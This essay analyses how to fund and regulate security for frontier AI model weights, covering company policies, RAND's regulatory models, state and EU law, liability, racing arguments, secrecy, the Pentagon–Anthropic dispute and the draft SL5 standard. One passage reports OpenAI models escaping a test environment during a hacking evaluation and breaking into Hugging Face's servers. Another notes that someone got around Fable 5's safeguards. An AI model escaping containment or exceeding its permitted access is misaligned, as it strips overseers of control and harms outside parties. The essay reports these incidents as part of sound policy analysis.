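If neither a law nor a contract requires strong security, the public has to rely on the companies' own policies. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the security promises in the policies that three companies had published by 2025.

By then Google DeepMind's policy went up to roughly SL4, but only for models that had largely taken over AI research from humans. Google DeepMind also called its security levels recommendations. OpenAI's "High" standard did not specify which attackers it should stop, though AI Lab Watch thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI promised to define a "Critical" standard later. Anthropic said its next standard would protect against state-level adversaries, but had not yet worked out the details.

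Anthropic also weakened a promise in May 2025, when it revised its standard to no longer require protection against any sophisticated insiders. AI Lab Watch says Anthropic made the change at the last minute, and infers that it did so because the standard was about to apply and the company could not meet the old version. An outsider who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee can do, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

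All three policies let the company do less if its competitors do less. DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more careful than the rival, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Anthropic reserved a similar right and promised to press the US government for regulation if it used that right.

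These clauses make each company's promise depend on its least careful competitor. They are understandable, because a company that spends heavily on security while a rival releases an equally dangerous model may lose its position without making anyone much safer. AI Lab Watch adds that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, so each will suspect the others of cutting corners. An inspector with legal powers could help with that.

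The promises have been somewhat useful. Outsiders noticed Anthropic's retreat because the company had published its standard, and the policy probably led it to install some of its current controls. AI Lab Watch does not think companies need SL5 yet, but like Nevo, it wants them to prepare so that they could adopt it quickly. Even this preparation is optional, though, because Anthropic is free to drop its "moonshot" security projects.

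### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues looked for alternatives in industries that have faced a similar problem, studying US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, medical records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. For each scheme they asked who ran it, what it required, how compliance was checked and what happened to companies that failed. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, mainly to learn which measures AI companies found hardest and where the government could help.

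The comparison makes sense because AI has almost no regulatory history, but the evidence is limited. Few of the people the researchers interviewed currently worked at AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. There was also too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. The researchers could therefore describe what tends to make companies comply, but not say which kind of scheme produces the best security.

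Their clearest finding is that someone independent has to check compliance. The US health department at first relied largely on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of medical records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread violations. The Defense Department had a similar experience with its contractors. Checking also requires enough staff. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. Staffing should be easier for AI, because an inspectorate would have only a handful of frontier developers to visit.

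From these cases the researchers built four models for AI:

- **A legal mandate.** Congress would turn CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into a regulator. Developers would register their models, and those above 10^26 training operations would face the strictest rules. They would submit security plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and undergo inspections and government attack tests. The regulator could fine them or halt their training.
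- **Authorisation for federal use.** Agencies could buy AI only from developers that had passed an outside audit. The requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the work. A developer that fell short would lose its authorisation, and with it the government's business. This is a form of conditional support.
- **Industry certification.** Developers would form a consortium, write shared standards and hire outside auditors. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to obey the rules. The consortium could publicly expel a company that broke them.
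- **Self-regulation with government help.** Each company would choose its own security. The government would help to write standards, share intelligence, test defences and vet staff.

| Model | Highest level it aims for | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | SL3 to SL4 | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | SL5, for Secret and Top Secret work | Medium | Medium | Medium |
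| Industry certification | Members decide | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with help | Each company decides | Low | Low | Light |

The last three columns record the judgements of the researchers, who rate the mandate highest on security mainly because it would cover every high-risk developer and the regulator could force them to comply. Yet its strictest rules correspond only to SL3 and SL4. Only federal authorisation would require SL5, and only for the most sensitive government work. The government could combine the two models by using a mandate to bring every frontier developer up to SL3 or SL4 and requiring SL5 from companies that want to handle its secrets. The price of those contracts would determine how much of the extra cost taxpayers bore.

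The proposed fines also look small for companies of this size. For the worst violations, the researchers suggest $10 million plus $5 million a day, perhaps with a cap of 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach that cap, $400 million, after 78 days. If compliance cost $2 billion a year, paying the fine would be cheaper. The company would probably worry more about the regulator's power to halt training.

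A fixed computing threshold would also become outdated. As training methods improve, a developer could build an equally capable model with less computing and fall below the top tier, so the regulator would have to keep revising the threshold or test what models can do instead.

Mitch and colleagues say that companies would bear the costs under a mandate. They worry that companies with no say in the rules will do the minimum and treat security as a checklist. An industry consortium might get more willing cooperation, but it would have little power over a company that refused to join. The researchers do not recommend a single model. They think the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers believe AI could become, and that strict government rules are more appropriate if a catastrophe is possible.

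### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law) requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders.

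SB 53 does not set a level of security. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), notes that the law specifies no standards and expects companies to look to existing federal and international ones. A company could therefore comply by promising SL2 and delivering it. The law still improves on voluntary promises, because a company that breaks its published framework is now acting illegally. But a company can revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could probably have made its exception for insiders under this law too.

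AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, requires a developer to report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it for spying for years without the developer having to report the theft as such an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for any company large enough to face it, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

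New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill, on the New York State Senate website, counted theft of weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and signed them in March 2026. The amended version has the same requirement on unreleased weights as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

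New York's law may prove stronger in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's financial regulator, which has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The regulator might use those powers to set more specific requirements. New York also makes the companies pay, at least on a small scale. According to BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill, large developers must contribute to the cost of supervising them, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

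Federal opposition could weaken both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that house them. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also encrypt stored weights, restrict access to them, check the backgrounds of people with access and bring in outside security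 reviewers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The code is voluntary, but the duty in the Act is binding. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Even so, the code does not clearly require protection against a leading state's top-priority operations.

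### Liability

A government could also let companies choose their own level of security and make them pay for any harm that follows a theft. This appeals to people who doubt that regulators can keep up with AI. Gertz and Kilcrease, who think rigid rules are unlikely to work, want legislators to settle in advance who is liable when AI causes harm. They also want to encourage a market in AI insurance.

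In principle, liability makes a company take harm to others into account. Let x be the amount it spends on security, p(x) the remaining chance of a harmful theft, and H the harm. Society's total expected cost is x + p(x)H. If the company must pay for all the harm, it will choose the x that minimizes this total, which is also the best choice for society.

But a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analyses companies that are "judgment proof", meaning they could not pay the damages a court might award. If a company's assets, A, are smaller than the harm, its expected cost is only x + p(x)A, where x is its spending on security and p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending. It will therefore spend too little on security.

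Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and the theft of its model could do $500 billion of damage. A security measure costing $1 billion a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The measure is well worth its cost to society because it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. The developer would not buy it, because its own expected loss would fall by only 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million.

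Shavell showed that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where the company pays only if it took too little care. In the example, a company without the measure would face a 3 per cent chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $1.5 billion. If a court would regard the measure as sufficient care, the company would spend $1 billion on it to avoid that whole liability. However, the court has to know how much care was enough. Security experts disagree deeply about SL4 and SL5, so judges would probably struggle to decide unless a law or regulator had already set the standard, in which case liability would supplement a mandate.

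The victims also have to win their case. A hospital crippled by a cyberattack would need to discover that the attackers had used a stolen model, work out whose it was, and persuade a court to hold the developer liable for a crime committed by a foreign state. If only one theft in five led to a successful claim, the expected liability in the example would fall from $1.5 billion to $300 million, and buying the measure would no longer save the company money, even under the negligence rule.

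Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect a developer's defences. Insurance would work best for thefts by criminals, because insurers have long excluded acts of war from their policies and may be equally unwilling to cover an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Liability therefore seems least useful for attacks by states, which are the main concern in this debate.

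### What a mandate cannot supply

A law can require companies to spend money on security, but money alone won't get them everything they need, such as detailed technical standards. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND listed for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards. Several important measures had no detailed standard, including some for monitoring how people and programs interact with model weights. A regulator could still require developers to keep out state attackers and let them work out how, but it would need a way to check whether they had succeeded.

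The best evidence would come from people who know how those attackers operate, and much of that knowledge is classified. Rosen thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of SL3 and says they would benefit from secret threat assessments and government expertise. Government testers can imitate particular foreign intelligence services and run longer tests. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months.

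Government help has limits as well. People interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that official information was sometimes irrelevant or hard to act on, and one said it contained too much technical detail and too few assessments that could guide executives. Government attack teams are short of staff, and CISA lost some of its testers in 2025. Testing AI companies regularly would require more staff, whom the companies could pay for through fees, as they will for their supervision in New York. The need for government expertise is therefore a good reason for government involvement, but not always for a subsidy.

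The harder objection is that a national mandate burdens only the companies it covers. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers and help competitors in China that face no such rules. Rosen agrees that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow model development.

Weak security can help those competitors too. If a Chinese developer can steal an American model soon after its training ends, the American company gains little from moving quickly. AI Lab Watch similarly argues that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the developer cannot risk slowing down for safety. The right comparison is between how many months a mandate would delay American companies and how many months a theft would save their rivals.

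A mandate can also cover foreign companies. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The United States could set similar conditions for selling AI in the American market, which would put foreign and American companies on equal terms there. These conditions would not affect Chinese developers that sold only at home or worked for their own government, so the objection still holds for those competitors.

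## The case against much higher security or closer ties to the state

People who argue over who should pay for security usually agree that AI companies need more of it. Some sceptics doubt this because they think making models impossible to steal would make the race to build them more dangerous. Others want better security but worry about the secrecy and government power that might come with it.

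### Would better security speed up the race?

*Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a short post by Jordan on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring little profit or military advantage, so few people would invest in it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race. The real world is in between, and better security moves it towards the second extreme.

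Better security can intensify a race between countries to develop AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading country is 12 months ahead of its rival and gains $5 billion from each month that it alone has the best model. If nobody steals the model, the lead is worth $60 billion. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of stealing the model as soon as training ends, the lead's expected value is only $12 billion. Security that cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent raises that value to $54 billion, so the leader has reason to spend more on getting ahead. The rival also has more reason to hurry, because it can no longer expect to steal the model if it comes second.

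This reasoning fits governments better than companies. A developer earns money by selling access to its models, and a foreign thief would struggle to sell a stolen American model openly to American customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have raced each other for years with security that reviewers rate at SL3 or lower, so weak security doesn't remove the incentive to race.

The argument also assumes that theft is the main way to catch up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026. The White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which does not require stealing its weights. If rivals can catch up within a few quarters by other means, even perfect protection of the weights would not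 make a lead last long.

The main reply to the racing argument, made by AI Lab Watch, is that easy theft makes it risky to slow down for safety. In the invented example, the leader wants to spend six months testing its model for dangers before building the next one. With weak security, there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival catches up immediately, leaving the leader no time to spare. With strong security, the leader has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the tests while still ahead. Theft also gives the model to a second developer, which may be less careful with it.

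Security makes such a pause possible but does not guarantee one. A company whose closest competitor is another American company may feel just as rushed after Chinese spies lose their access. The benefit is therefore largest when the nearest rival is a foreign developer that would otherwise steal the model, or when one government can slow all its developers at once.

People also disagree about how bad a race would be. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be decisive in military competition and concludes that the United States must secure its developers to win. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), discusses how faster development could make relations between rival powers more stable. But a state that fears losing and cannot steal the winning model might try to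 sabotage it instead.

The drawback of SL5 raised in the racing argument is real, but nobody has measured it, and the reply seems at least as strong. The racing argument is also an objection to the security itself, so it applies equally to a mandate, a subsidy and a company's voluntary spending on SL5.

### Secrecy and concentration of power

SL5's supervised rooms and the state secrecy in Arnold's plan would keep out spies, but they could also exclude safety researchers, journalists and foreign regulators.

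In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, investigated what had gone wrong. In *Locked Down*, an essay on AI and state power, Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse if an underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency had led the investigation instead.

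Leicht worries that secrecy reinforces itself. Once information about AI is classified, the intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and facilities to make AI policy, and people without clearances cannot check this claim. The government could also use the best AI to keep control of AI, for example by monitoring chips and other developers. AI would be much easier to control than encryption, which states failed to restrict, because AI depends on large data centres and heavy investment.

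He still thinks the security risks are real and that more state control is inevitable, but he recommends distributing the power. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and an investigator of AI incidents modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which can demand evidence but does not regulate airlines.

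Protecting weights requires less secrecy than these worries suggest. An outside tester can question a model without being able to copy it, and a company can publish the test results. Anthropic told the public about "Model 2" without releasing it. Algorithmic insights are harder to protect without secrecy, because publishing a better training method gives it away, so a government that insists on protecting them will need much more secrecy.

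The White House has already restricted outside testing, at least temporarily. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). That is a reasonable concern, but the British institute is one of the few outside bodies that tested Anthropic's safeguards before the release of Fable 5.

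Even the civilian agencies may not be very independent. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office after being asked to. Leicht was counting on this kind of agency as a counterweight.

Closer ties to the state can also create new security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. If several developers give one agency their secrets, a spy who gets into that agency might not need to break into the companies.

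### Open-weight models

Advocates of open-weight models think wide access to AI makes people safer. Stout argues on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market that defences need to be as widespread as the threats, which reach billions of devices. A frontier subscription costing $200 a month cannot protect all those devices, but a free model running locally might detect phishing emails or check activity logs for signs of an intruder. DARPA released the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source partly for this reason.

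Stout also argues that open models hold down prices, and that banning them would give a small group of American companies a legally protected advantage. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, says open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models, which is close to Jordan's point that nobody would pay to train a model that everyone could take. Stout replies that Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of profitable businesses in mobile phones and cloud computing. Linux's success also suggests that Jordan exaggerates how much easy theft would reduce investment.

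Open weights also help attackers, because developers can't enforce their safeguards on a downloaded model any more than on a stolen one. Leicht notes that the filters that eventually satisfied the US government about Fable 5 could never work on an open-weight model.

But one developer can guard its weights while another publishes its own. Stout wants AI companies to improve their security, and thinks that restricting open models while tolerating weak security at the big companies would create moral hazard, because those companies would escape competition and leave the public with the risk.

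Openness is a stronger argument against some mandates than against subsidies. A law requiring every developer above a certain size to keep its weights at SL4 would make publishing those weights illegal, while a grant for better security would leave developers free to publish.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

People who worry about state control also fear that a company that depends on government help will find it hard to refuse the government anything. The American disputes of 2026 show how much power the government already has over AI developers, but none involved a security subsidy, so they cannot settle how officials would use one.

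Anthropic had a close relationship with the Defense Department. The department had cleared the company to work on Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department later demanded permission for "all lawful uses".

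On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

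Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for the company. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper chance to respond. The evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military was running it, although the department had claimed that the company might tamper with the model during a military operation. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI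 models whose workings nobody fully understands.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government in the other case. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). It also found no breach of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

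The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about its own purchases. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Even the California judge agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but the ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors went much further.

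This dispute is good evidence that officials will use security powers to change how a company lets them use its models. Passing the government's vetting did not protect Anthropic. But officials did not threaten to withdraw help against foreign spies, and they kept discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company during the dispute. Turning down public money for security would not have protected Anthropic either, because the Defense Production Act and the supply-chain laws apply whether or not a company takes a subsidy.

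### Export controls and the unpublished framework

The government showed in June 2026 that it could also stop a developer from serving its private customers. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had to shut off both models for all users because it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

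Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

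The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The order shows that a developer can lose its best products within hours even if it has taken no public money for security. It had nothing to do with stolen weights, and there is no evidence that it was a punishment for the Pentagon dispute.

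Ten days before that order, Trump had set up a process for companies to show the government their models before release. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets developers give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive a model. It explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Many observers think the process is not voluntary in practice. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would, under pressure from the administration, at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" system, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing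 System* reached much the same conclusion from the political left. A developer has a strong incentive to volunteer after seeing a competitor lose its best models for more than two weeks.

Most details of the process are secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order classified the tests and the threshold for deciding which models they cover, but not the framework for working with companies. The White House still decided in August not to publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or which partners would get early access.

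The secret review framework gives companies that have seen its rules an advantage over those that have not. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that large technology companies were meanwhile pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. No public evidence shows that companies received security help in return for accepting the framework, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they cannot read the terms.

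The clearest written link between security help and compliance is in the national security memorandum Trump signed in June. The White House told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. CFR reads this as covering companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists sharing threat intelligence as one possible reason.

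An agency could therefore decide that it needed special permission to keep sharing intelligence with a disobedient developer. But the rule covers contracts, and an agency can warn a company about a spy without one. The part of the memorandum that offers security partnerships to "willing" companies does not require them to accept any terms on how the government uses their models.

### Which objections safeguards could meet

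If the racing argument is right, it counts against funding SL5 in any form, and no safeguard would fully answer it. The other objections depend on how the government provides help. The government could give independent evaluators secure access to models, publish their main findings and protect employees who report problems. It could also leave open-weight developers free to publish their models, and share publicly funded security tools with them.

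Safeguards against state control should depend on how much a company would lose if the government withdrew its support:

| Form of help | What officials could later withhold | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and security tools | Almost nothing, because developers keep what they have | A permanent open licence |
| Threat warnings and attack tests | Future warnings and tests | A legal duty to warn any developer under attack |
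| Contract payments | Revenue and access to government customers | Reasons and a hearing before officials end the contract |
| Space in a government data centre | The machines running the company's models | A long lease, limits on official access and a backup site |

A company can keep using a publicly funded encryption tool after a dispute with the government, but it is in a much weaker position if its only secure copy of a model is in a government building. Nevo's full-scale data centres would therefore need far stronger legal protections than his research programmes.

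Legal protections work only if officials follow them or courts enforce them quickly. One of the laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic required officials to consult colleagues, explain the risk to Congress and find that no less drastic measure was reasonably available. The California court found nothing in the record showing which alternatives officials had considered, and the Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. Anthropic still waited six months for that judgment. A developer that ran its main models in a government data centre might not survive six months without access to them.

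## What the highest levels of security require and cost

Nobody has published a detailed costing of SL5. The fullest account of what it would require comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force began in March 2025, and about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms now work on its technical questions. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, without committing them to do so.

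### The draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 controls in ten families, including staff vetting, building security, supply chains and networks. The controls form an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which means they keep the catalogue's wording and add instructions for a particular use. For example, under the catalogue, an organisation requires two people's approval for whichever actions it considers sensitive. The overlay adds that when the action involves model weights, one of the two must have the company's highest internal clearance. Many high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so they can see exactly what SL5 would add.

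The 43 controls account for only part of the cost. This first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security rules, and the plan is to map those in later versions.

The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the outside world, which runs inside "Red Zones". These are sealed rooms built to the rules US intelligence agencies use for their secret facilities, with shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and interlocking doors that stop one person slipping in behind another. The inner layer is a set of "Weight Enclaves" within this network, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Code runs in an enclave only after the company has tested and signed it, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively.

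As a last defense, hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave. For illustration, suppose a model's weights take up five terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take about 15 months, even if nobody noticed. The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for roughly 300 simultaneous conversations at 100 tokens a second each. That might be enough for a research team, but not for millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

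The standard therefore gives a company no way to sell public access to a protected model. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The standard would suit a model like Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", but not Mythos 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so Anthropic would have to stop selling it to the public.

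### Why the work has to start years ahead

Radio shielding, sealed walls and filtered power are much easier to build into a data centre than to add afterwards. The standard also requires each enclave to fit in a single facility and prohibits direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the data limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. A company that trains one model across several sites might need to find a new training method or build one very large site. The standard lists as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection well enough to relax this rule.

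Chips may take even longer. The standard calls for AI chips that keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, block access from the computer they are plugged into, and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not try to defend against physical attacks. These features have to be designed in before the chip is manufactured, so a company that wants them in 2028 must persuade a chip maker to add them well before then.

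A company also needs time to build a workforce it can trust. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, each with its own vetting and monitoring. Every employee would fill in a private version of the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It would also have to work out how much monitoring is legal in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

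The task force wants a company to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. Nobody can build a shielded data centre or design a chip in that time, so most of the money would have to be spent before anyone knew whether SL5 was necessary.

This makes keeping the option open more expensive than it first appears. Nevo's case for developing the tools early is strongest if research is cheap and construction can wait, but a six-month deadline leaves no time to delay construction. A company could waste less by building a data centre with the shielding and doors already in place and using it for ordinary business until it needed SL5.

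Private companies have weak reasons to make these early investments. A chip maker, for example, will hesitate to add expensive features that only a handful of customers may use. The government could share the risk by funding the design or promising to buy some of the chips. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that a RAND strategy paper on superintelligence makes a similar case for spending now to preserve options. Public money is easier to justify here than for guards or ordinary software updates, which a company can buy when it needs them.

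### The published estimates

The available figures are rough, and most of them concern time:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale secure data centres | No calculation given |
| Ladish | About a third of an AI company's budget | Personal guess in February 2024 |
| Ladish, citing RAND | Up to five years for some of the research | His account of RAND's early work |
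| RAND | Some measures "may require years" | Expert interviews and published sources |
| Nevo | Two to three years for a national programme | Proposed schedule |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months to activate | Target, informed by workshops with industry |

Neither the standard nor the available accounts of the *Financial Times* report on OpenAI and Anthropic give cost figures. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, warns in its summary that stronger security could cost the companies heavily, but gives no figure.

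"Tens of billions" could mean $20 billion or $90 billion. Nevo also does not say whether the figure includes the AI chips, which are a large part of the cost of any AI data centre. A company that would have bought the chips anyway should not count them as a cost of security. Suppose a secure data centre costs $40 billion and an ordinary one with the same computing power costs $34 billion. The security costs only $6 billion, though news reports would probably give the full $40 billion. A government that paid the full amount would spend most of it on computing power rather than security.

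The total could be higher than Nevo's figure, which covers buildings. A company would also have to pay every year for vetting, guards, monitoring and specially written software, and some of RAND's eight layers of defence would need their own staff.

The time estimates agree more closely. Five years from Ladish's talk is early 2029, which fits the task force's target. But the estimates are not independent, because all these authors draw on RAND's work, and the task force's date is a target rather than a forecast. Thiergart (2025) said in the talk *Security* that the infrastructure needed to be ready within one to two years and that the effort was probably about three years late. Her task force thinks companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5, unless something changes. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so even a programme that met its target might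 finish too late to protect the models that most needed it.

### Slower research, narrower hiring and restricted access

A company's largest cost may be slower work. Thiergart said that strict compartments, in which people know only what their own job requires, would reduce AI companies' productivity to a prohibitive degree. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. None of these sources measured the loss. For example, if a company spends $40 billion a year on research and SL5 makes that research 10 per cent less productive, it loses the equivalent of $4 billion a year. Over a decade, that would be more than many data centres cost.

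Some of the delay would affect safety research. Studying how a model works internally requires direct access to its weights, so under the standard this work would happen in the enclaves, where researchers cannot improvise with code. To limit the delay, the standard allows people and AI models to run quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments without the protected weights. This helps with new training ideas that researchers can test on a small model, but much less with research on the protected model itself.

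Security can also waste computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an intrusion. A $20 billion cluster of chips that lasts four years costs about $14 million a day, not counting electricity. A company that stops the cluster for three days because of a suspicious signal loses more than $40 million, even if the alarm was false. After a few false alarms, managers may be tempted to keep training models while they investigate.

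**Hiring.** Background checks for government jobs can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers originally come from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Thiergart thinks that AI companies could not replace their many foreign employees, some of whom hold critical positions, and that the US clearance process is too slow for the industry. The standard therefore relies on private vetting and does not require US citizenship. It describes this approach as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but probably not enough against the best intelligence services. The government could help at little cost by doing its own checks faster.

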